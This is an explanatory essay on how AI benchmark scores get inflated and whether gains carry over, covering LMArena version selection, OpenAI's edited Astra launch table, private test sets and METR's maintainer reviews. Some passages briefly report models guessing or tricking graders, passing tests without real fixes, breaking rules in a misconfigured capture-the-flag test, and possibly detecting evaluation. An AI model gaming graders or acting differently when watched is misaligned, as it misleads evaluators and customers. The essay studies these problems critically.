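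The versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score also helps the developer find a better model. If their true scores vary with standard deviation τ and chance adds variation with standard deviation σ, the real share of the winner's apparent lead is, on average, τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ and σ both at 2 points, the best of 27 versions will look about 5.7 points better than the average version, and half of that lead will be real. Retesting the winner on new problems would remove the luck. Customers benefit from the real improvement only if the developer releases the winning version.

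### Llama 4 on LMArena

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score from a version that it wasn't releasing. Its launch post praised the performance-to-cost ratio of Maverick, one of two models available for download, and in the same sentence cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That rating put the experimental version second on the leaderboard.

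The Decoder reported that testers soon noticed Maverick did much worse elsewhere than on LMArena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. The experimental version gave long, neatly formatted answers, which voters tend to like. That version fell from second place to fifth when LMArena switched on a setting that tries to separate content from style. The downloadable version, which LMArena added a few days later, ranked 32nd, though neighbouring models often differ only marginally.

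LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head votes involving the experimental version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of custom versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* called the answer somewhat evasive, but noted that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. According to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said a more serious rumour, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, was "simply not true".

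In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", which would mean that no single model available to users matched the full table of scores. The Decoder reports that LeCun was criticising Meta's AI operation generally as he left, so he may have judged it harshly. But his account fits what Meta had already acknowledged about LMArena, and extends it to other benchmarks. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can choose a different version for each test without training any of them on the answers.

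### Twenty-seven private versions

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To count the unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 such models from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on LMArena's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs.

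Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few battles.

Meta's private scores weren't available, so "The Leaderboard Illusion" uses a simulation to estimate how much a company can raise its LMArena score by testing several versions and choosing the best. On LMArena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain. Its summary of the simulation reports about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but its main text reports about 50 points from testing 20.

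In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation's result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and that this assumption was not based on real data. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes per version against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would be rated about 14 points too high.

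In a real test, Singh and colleagues also submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names, and it got ratings of 1052 and 1069. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But four other models sat between the two ratings, so a company allowed to keep only the better one would have gained four places through noise alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

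LMArena also said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, and that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Willison thought this missed the most interesting point, which was that a company could test dozens of versions, release the winner and leave the other scores unpublished. The Llama 4 ranking was also an exception to the rule about publishing scores, since the version on the leaderboard was not the one people could download.

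LMArena has the better argument about luck, because new votes on a released model cancel it out. But new votes can't correct for a company choosing the version that best suits LMArena's voters, because the new voters have much the same tastes.

### Training on the votes

Private testing also gives companies data, because they see what LMArena's users ask in every battle their models enter. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

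To measure how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, varying only the share of LMArena data in the mix. They compared each result with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from LMArena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no LMArena data, 42.7% when that data made up 30% of the mix, and 49.9% when it made up 70%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly.

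LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a different test from LMArena, with fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's, but that correlation was measured on ordinary models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on LMArena's prompts. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps models answer LMArena's kind of question. It doesn't measure how many rating points a model would gain, or show that OpenAI or Google trained on the data they received.

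### What LMArena changed

In its response, LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The policy that LMArena (2025) published that September covers any model that a company tested anonymously before release, but it requires "enough" fresh votes without giving a number. The leaderboard now includes only models that the public can use, which addresses the Llama 4 problem.

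Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit simultaneous tests, for example to three per company. The September policy still allows multiple private versions. LMArena still gives their results only to the company, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a model was the company's only attempt or the best of 27.

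### The edits to Astra's launch table

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra announcement on the afternoon of 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* and found that five metrics had changed. OpenAI first told Fortune that a software bug had caused the withdrawal, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said it couldn't disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it.

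| Result | First version | Later version | OpenAI's table, 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Internal ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
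| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The FrontierMath change helped Astra most. Its score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to almost 20 during the hours when many people were first reading the post. Forlini gives Fable's score on 4 September as 83%, which may have been another temporary figure or a mix-up with Sol's score.

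But OpenAI soon reversed the most flattering changes. The edits Forlini found that were still in place on 5 September added 0.2 points to Astra's score and 1.5 and 1.9 points to those of two Claude models. Some later edits also favoured Anthropic. By 10 September, OpenAI had raised the older Claude Fable 5's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 from 87.8% to 90.2%.

Reports conflict on which test produced Sol's jump from 5.5% to 11.5%. The 5.5% comes from the internal version of ExploitBench, built from 20 newer flaws, as Forlini reported. TNW attributed the jump to ExploitBench itself, but Sol scores 78.5% on that test in OpenAI's table.

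OpenAI lists Sol's score as 5.5% in its table and gives a higher score, 11.5%, in a footnote. It has offered a reason for preferring each. It told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol. In the footnote, it instead calls the 5.5% an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers would not face, and says that Sol scored 11.5% "when hitting fewer limits". The choice changes the comparison with Astra, whose 39% is about seven times the lower score but only about three and a half times the higher one.

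### The best score at any effort

Before the launch, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published score was 99.9%. ARC Prize's adapter scores were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched from reporting the score at maximum effort to reporting the highest score at any setting.

OpenAI's tables carry the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The disclaimer is useful, but it means different rows may come from different effort settings. Reporting the maximum is milder than what LeCun described at Meta, because customers can choose an effort level too, although they have no answer key to show which level will work best on a given task. If the top few settings are about equally good, the maximum also partly reflects luck.

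An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few points, depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and that the company made fixes so the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Noise could explain the smaller changes, but it is a less plausible explanation for Fable's 10-point drop, which corresponds to four of the 41 problems. The highest of several noisy scores is also not the best estimate of a model's performance, because it is too high on average.

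Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected benchmaxxing, which here means rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. They told Fortune that a company can do this very quickly and that "it's better for their marketing". They also complained that Astra's system card omits the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody can judge the change from 4.2% to 2%. A difference of about two answers in a 100-item test could easily be chance, but a difference of about 220 in a 10,000-item test could not.

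Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the edits. He said the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch, so scores change too. His explanation is plausible, particularly since several edits helped rivals or were soon reversed. It doesn't rule out benchmaxxing, though, because a team that reruns tests for ordinary reasons still has to decide which result to publish. The archived copies don't show any results OpenAI may have discarded.

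### Copied scores for rivals

A developer usually has many results to choose from for its own model and only one for each rival. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in the week of Astra's launch. He found that they combined new test results for each company's own model with scores copied from elsewhere. Google and Meta say so in their published methods. Marie inferred that OpenAI did the same because several rows in Astra's tables repeated sequences of figures from Anthropic's tables.

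Marie thinks it is acceptable to quote a published score if the test conditions match. But a company may search for the best settings for its own model and compare it with rivals' results that are older or were run at lower effort. If a developer reports the best of 27 results for its own model and a single result for an equally good rival, its model will lead by 4 points on average when the random error is 2 points.

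The conditions behind copied scores can also differ widely. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta's table listed the same model at 50.3%. One company can also publish different scores for the same rival model. A week after the launch, the Hong Kong edition of OpenAI's announcement listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 62.1% on HealthBench Professional, only 1.3 points behind Astra. The main edition listed it at 58.1%, based on OpenAI's own test. The Hong Kong page still contained a placeholder for a link, so it was probably an earlier draft.

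### What a reader would need to know

A reader could correct a score for selection only if the developer disclosed how many versions, prompts, settings and runs it tried, how much the results varied, and how it chose which result to publish. For example, if a developer reported 91% as the best of ten runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the reader could subtract 3 points and expect about 88% from a typical run. The developer would also have to identify the exact model version, say whether customers can use it, give the number of test items, and state where each rival's score came from and under what conditions.

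Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's count, since they can't see unpublished runs. LMArena doesn't have this problem because it hosts the tests and knows how many versions each company submitted. It could publish that number beside each rating without revealing the private scores. For tests that a developer runs itself, a better approach is to choose the version and settings using one set of problems, then run the final test once on another.

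Reporting rules cover only parts of this. LMArena's 2025 policy requires the listed model to be public, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose how many versions came before it. ARC Prize now labels its scores by harness. Chen told Fortune that he would like an industry norm of explaining what changed in a test whenever a company revises a score, which suggests that companies weren't routinely doing so in September 2026. OpenAI's footnote about Sol comes fairly close to this norm. It gives both scores and a reason for the difference, but it doesn't mention that the table had changed.

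## Do benchmark gains carry over to other tasks?

Even if a developer disclosed every version and every run, its score would measure performance only on the tasks in the test, and most customers want help with other tasks. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress carries over by writing fresh problems, keeping problems private, asking people to judge the same output, comparing benchmarks with each other and trying problems that nobody has solved.

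Progress on a famous benchmark can be real even if models score lower on a new test. Suppose a model scores 40% on the benchmark and 20% on fresh problems, and its successor scores 60% and 40%. The benchmark overstates both models' performance on fresh problems by 20 points, but the successor still gains 20 points on each test.

### Fresh problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested whether models had learned school arithmetic or memorised GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. It compared their scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new problems that people wrote in the same style and at about the same difficulty. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new problems. Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little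 sign of a drop.

The method depends on matching the difficulty, because

drop in score = advantage from familiarity + difference in difficulty

and the tester observes only the total. School arithmetic is easy to match. Software faults and research mathematics are much harder, since nobody can count the steps in advance.

Some coding benchmarks continually add problems with release dates instead of writing special ones. Testers can then score a model using only problems released after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench works this way, although Artificial Analysis now lists it among its legacy tests.

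OpenAI recently reported results for Astra on two versions of ExploitBench, one with older software flaws and the other with recent ones.

| Model | Older flaws | Recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| Astra's gain | 21.5 points | 27.5 to 33.5 points |

Both models did far worse on the recent flaws than on the older ones. Memorisation may be part of the reason, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra's gain over Sol was at least as large on the recent flaws, so memorising the older ones can't explain it. The older test probably understates the gain, since Astra got the maximum score on it. But there are only 20 recent flaws, OpenAI chose them and ran the test, and nobody outside the company can repeat it.

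### Private problems and the new Intelligence Index

New problems become less useful as a test once they are public, so some testers never publish theirs. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September that private test sets or answers now made up 40% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, double the earlier share, to make the index harder for developers to game. The next update raised the share to 45%, according to an announcement reproduced by the newsletter The Code.

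Version 5 followed in late October. The table that Artificial Analysis publishes confirms that the private share is now 60%.

| Test | Subject | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall and hallucination | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes |
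| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-written questions | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | No |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reportedly fell from fourth place to ninth in the new version of the index. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi, whose weights were due within days, scored 46. The article concludes that the private questions removed gains that came from optimising for public ones.

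That explanation doesn't fit the results very well. IT之家 itself singles out HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science as the tests with the starkest gaps, and neither is private. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about 3 points of Opus's 12-point lead. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%, so that test adds at most 4.4 points to Opus's lead. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which has been around for some time, so a model that had relied on memorising public questions ought to do relatively well on it.

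Kimi held up better on several private tests. It scored 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, almost matching the 25.7% of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is 4 points ahead on the whole index. Kimi's predecessor came second on the fully private AA-Briefcase in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). In *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro also led Gemini 4 Carbon, then the highest-ranked model, on knowledge work. Private tests make up four-fifths of that category.

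Version 5 also spreads scores out for reasons unrelated to privacy. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. Each comparison is of a model with itself, so training on public questions probably doesn't explain the growth. Harder tasks that reward longer reasoning are a better explanation. If the gap between Kimi and the leader grew by the same proportion, it would increase from 3 points to roughly 4 to 6. The other 6 to 8 points of the Version 5 gap would need a different explanation, such as the change of subjects.

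Kimi may still have benefited from training towards older benchmarks. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, but this performance didn't carry over to Terminal-Bench-Science, a closely related command-line test of scientific work, where it scored only about half that. Heavy training on ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks could explain the gap. Kimi could also be good with a command line but know less science, and its low score on HLE-Diamond fits this explanation.

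To isolate the effect of privacy, a tester must hold the tasks constant. Artificial Analysis could divide a new test at random, publish one half and compare new models on both halves a year later. Epoch's comparison of the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could and couldn't see came closest, but it had too few problems to detect anything but a very large advantage.

Keeping the questions private also prevents only some kinds of targeting. A developer can't easily train on questions it has never received, but it can buy hundreds of office projects or software tasks that resemble them. It has good reason to, because the index is now a headline benchmark itself. Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 Carbon lists the model's score on version 5 of the index first.

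### What maintainers thought of passing code

A model can also write code that passes a benchmark's tests but isn't good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review AI-written fixes as they would any proposed change. They could accept a fix or request changes, and had to explain any rejection.

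The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and 296 AI-written fixes. The fixes came from five models, GPT-5 and Claude models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though all of them had been good enough for the project at the time. Reviewers disagree and standards change, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose fixes were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

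| Measure | Average over the five models |
|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark's tests | About 56% |
| Accepted by maintainers | About 21% |
| Accepted, adjusted for the human baseline | About 32% |

The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It ranged across projects from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

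Many of the rejected fixes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of fixes that maintainers would accept hardly changed, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. Test scores alone would therefore have been misleading about when most of this progress happened.

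The gap also affects forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do. METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, and about 8 minutes if the maintainers had to accept the fix. Both figures are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are short, but the difference between them is large.

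METR's evidence on the rate of improvement is much weaker than its evidence on the level of performance. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% threshold. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Maintainers may be benefiting from nearly all of the improvement in test scores or from much less of it.

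Some features of the study put the models at a disadvantage. Each had one attempt and couldn't revise its fix in response to comments, as a human programmer usually would. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human fixes. METR thinks better prompting might resolve many of the complaints about quality, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But METR also helped the models by telling the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a fix come with its own tests.

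METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this assumption on only 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit later suggested that SWE-bench Verified has quite a few tests that reject valid fixes. The two findings don't conflict, because one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 19%. But METR may have slightly underestimated how many fixes maintainers would accept.

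The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and newer ones may write much better code. FrontierCode 2.0 is an attempt to measure this directly. It grades 132 tasks on whether a maintainer would merge the change, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Artificial Analysis's method uses tests and a language model that applies a written rubric, although IT之家 wrote that maintainers do the scoring. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best score among models with downloadable weights, 28%. METR's design could be used to check whether the automatic judge agrees with real maintainers.

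### Does progress on one benchmark appear on others?

When GPT-6 Astra launched, its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol looked very large on one benchmark and very small on another. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, but only 0.3 points higher on the version of the Intelligence Index in use at the time.

One day after the launch, Artificial Analysis updated the index and reported a 4-point gain for Astra, although the model hadn't changed. The update removed GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Astra beat Sol by about 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 62% of direct comparisons. On GDP.pdf, Astra scored 33.2% and Sol scored 28.2%.

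Astra looked no better than Sol partly because the older index included tests with little room for improvement. The update also gave more weight to private tests, and Astra came out further ahead. But a 4-point gain is still modest. Astra's large improvement at learning unfamiliar games was evidently a poor guide to how much it would improve at office work or factual recall.

Over longer periods, scores on many benchmarks do rise together. Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine them in its Capabilities Index. The environmental research group Globaia, which reproduces the index, explains that Epoch estimates a single capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using models that took several of the same tests. A simple model of this kind is

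expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an invented benchmark with D at 150 and a at 0.2, GPT-5 would score 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 2% and a model at 160 about 88%.

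This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, provided other models link their tests together. The Intelligence Index is less suited to comparisons over long periods because its tests keep changing. Globaia stopped using it for its historical chart after version 5 re-scored only the newest models. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis released a separate Progress Index for such comparisons, which is modelled on Epoch's index and covers models back to November 2022.

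Targeting could make one number predict a model's scores on many different tests, even though general ability is the natural explanation for that pattern. Suppose two models are equally capable, and the developer of one buys practice tasks that resemble each of ten popular benchmarks. If the practice adds 8 points to every score, that model will do better on all ten, and an index built from them will give it a higher capability score. Comparing the benchmarks with each other wouldn't reveal that the same spending raised all ten scores.

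The richest developers can afford both the most general training and the most practice material. Their models would then do well on every popular test for two reasons, and the correlation between scores wouldn't show how much each contributed. Any two scores that rise from 2023 to 2026 will also correlate over that period, even if they rise for unrelated reasons. Comparing models released in the same few months would be a stricter test.

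The train-before-test experiments by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt provide better evidence for a real general factor. If benchmarks had agreed mainly because some models had been trained more for them, agreement should have fallen when every model was given the same preparation. Instead, agreement increased. This doesn't settle the question for flagship models that outsiders can't train, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark rankings mostly reflect unequal preparation.

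A general factor is also less useful for choosing between the best models than for comparing generations. When version 5 of the index appeared, Opus 5.5 was first on three of the nine tests and Astra on two. Kimi was first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 despite being 12 points behind on the whole index. A customer whose work resembles one of those tests would do better to look at that test than at the average.

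### Problems without known answers

A model can't memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In September 2026, Epoch ran several models on FrontierMath Erdős, a collection of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two, and the others solved none. The benchmark uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a lucky guess at the final answer isn't enough.

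Astra solved two of the 68 open problems, about 3%, after scoring nearly 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve the open problems, which makes them a much harder selection than problems whose authors already had an answer. The gap therefore doesn't show that Astra's ability failed to carry over, but it is a reason not to take 98% on a set called "research-level" to mean that a model can do most mathematical research.

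The result is also much better evidence that Astra can solve new problems than that it is better than other models. Either proof would show that Astra could solve a problem without having seen its solution, unless an overlooked paper already contained one. But if Astra and one equally good rival solved two problems between them, Astra would solve both about a quarter of the time by chance. Several other models failed, which makes luck less likely, but two successes are still too few to show how much better Astra is.

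### The best-supported gains

The evidence that benchmark gains carry over is strongest for large improvements, made over a year or more, on problems whose answers a computer can check. Models now solve mathematics problems and exploit software flaws that they are very unlikely to have seen before, which earlier models mostly couldn't do. Memorisation and favourable settings can't explain new proofs, though they may have inflated many of the benchmark scores over that period.

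There is less evidence that everyday work has seen equally large gains. Code that passes tests may still need a lot of revision, and the evidence on whether that problem is shrinking is weak. METR notes that in early 2025 it found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, when the best models could already resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Those models are long out of date, but the slowdown would have been hard to predict from their scores.

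A lead of a few points over a rival is the weakest evidence that a model is better in general. Replacing a few tests added almost 4 points to Astra's lead over Sol in a single day, and most leads that developers advertise are not much larger.

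## Does the pursuit of scores change what developers build and how models behave?

Benchmarks can influence a model long before the final test. A company may choose which skills to work on with its next launch chart in mind, which affects how it allocates researchers' time, data and computing power. Training for high scores may also make a model more likely to guess when uncertain or to trick the grader. The evidence about models is much better than the evidence about companies, because outsiders can test a model but can't observe a company's internal planning.

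### Which skills get the researchers and computing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known account of how benchmarks might influence research. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed far behind. He also said they made strange mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complained.

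Sutskever thought the way researchers choose training tasks might explain a lot of this. Pretraining uses as much text as possible, so researchers don't have to think very hard about what to include, but in reinforcement learning (RL) they have to decide which environments to build. He said people "take inspiration from the evals" because they want the model to look good at release, and he thought they did it inadvertently.

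Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every algorithm and proof technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first student, except that developers give them even more practice.

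Sutskever knows the field well, but his remark about companies' environment teams was secondhand. He introduced it with "from what I hear" and didn't name a company or cite a document. He also suggested another explanation, that RL itself makes models too narrowly focused. His company competes with the ones he was describing, and he has staked it on new research rather than larger versions of existing methods.

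*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about the whole field, that language models are "optimized to be good test-takers". Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, but it is mostly about the mathematics of scoring and doesn't describe how OpenAI plans its research.

Nat McAleese denied that OpenAI had trained o1 or o3 on FrontierMath, and Ahmad Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Neither denied that benchmarks influenced what his company trained for. A developer can avoid training on a benchmark's problems and still choose to train a skill because the benchmark measures it, so both denials could be true without contradicting Sutskever.

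In a few known cases, a benchmark has affected a model. OpenAI included ARC's public puzzles in the training data for the first o3, and Meta submitted to LMArena a version of Llama 4 optimised for conversation. These decisions affected one model's data and one version of another model, which is much less than redirecting a research programme. A dated plan, a budget or an account from staff would be much stronger evidence of that, particularly if it showed a team dropping one project to raise a score on another. Such a choice would be expensive because, as Lambert stresses, raising scores is expensive.

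Models might also be best at the skills that benchmarks measure because RL and benchmarks both favor tasks that can be graded automatically. RL requires grading huge numbers of attempts, and a benchmark is much cheaper to run with an automatic grader. Mathematics problems with a single answer and code with tests suit both purposes, so a developer that ignored every public benchmark would probably still train heavily on mathematics and code.

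### Customers, costs and safety

The GPT-6.2 launch in November 2026 shows that benchmark results and customers' opinions can differ. The model did very well in OpenAI's charts, but thezvi collected mostly negative reactions from users. Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own work before release, reported that nobody on its team loved GPT-6.2 Astra. Every called the model a step back for writing and found that it stopped too early on longer coding projects. Several people working on difficult mathematics were much happier with it.

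One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had put its effort into what its charts measure, but also if it mainly wanted a model for scientific research. OpenAI's Noam Brown said he was most excited to see what discoveries people would make with the model. The reactions are a collection of posts, not a survey, so they aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the model's shortcomings in his launch announcement, writing that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. No headline benchmark measures that quality, so his statement is some evidence that customers' experience can change OpenAI's priorities, although it is only a promise. He also emphasised how few tokens the new models use. Using fewer tokens lowers a customer's bill and can help OpenAI's revenue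 without raising the model's best score.

Developers also work towards tests that the public never sees. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these tasks come from the company's own work, they are probably a better guide to everyday use than a public set of bug fixes. But OpenAI warns that models may sometimes detect that they are being tested.

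The clearest statement of a changed training plan concerns safety. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also added tests, including a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system. Anthropic deliberately misconfigured the exercise so that no permitted method would work, to test whether the model would then break the rules.

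Anthropic's statement is more specific than anything Sutskever said about benchmarks. But companies have more reason to disclose training changes made for safety than changes made to improve a benchmark chart, so the difference doesn't show that safety has more influence on research plans. Safety policies can also make a high score unwelcome. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities needs stronger safeguards before the company can release it.

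### Why guessing raises a score

The effect of scoring on a model's answers is easier to analyse. Kalai and colleagues study hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Hallucinations about facts such as birthdays originate in pretraining, not in benchmarks. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only learn it from a text that mentions it. "Why Language Models Hallucinate," by Kalai and colleagues, argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. The paper argues that models still don't say it often enough because of how benchmarks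 are usually scored.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it declines, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when p is tiny. For example, a model that doesn't know a person's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses a random date.

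The paper proposes to subtract points for errors. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t, tells the model what it is, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

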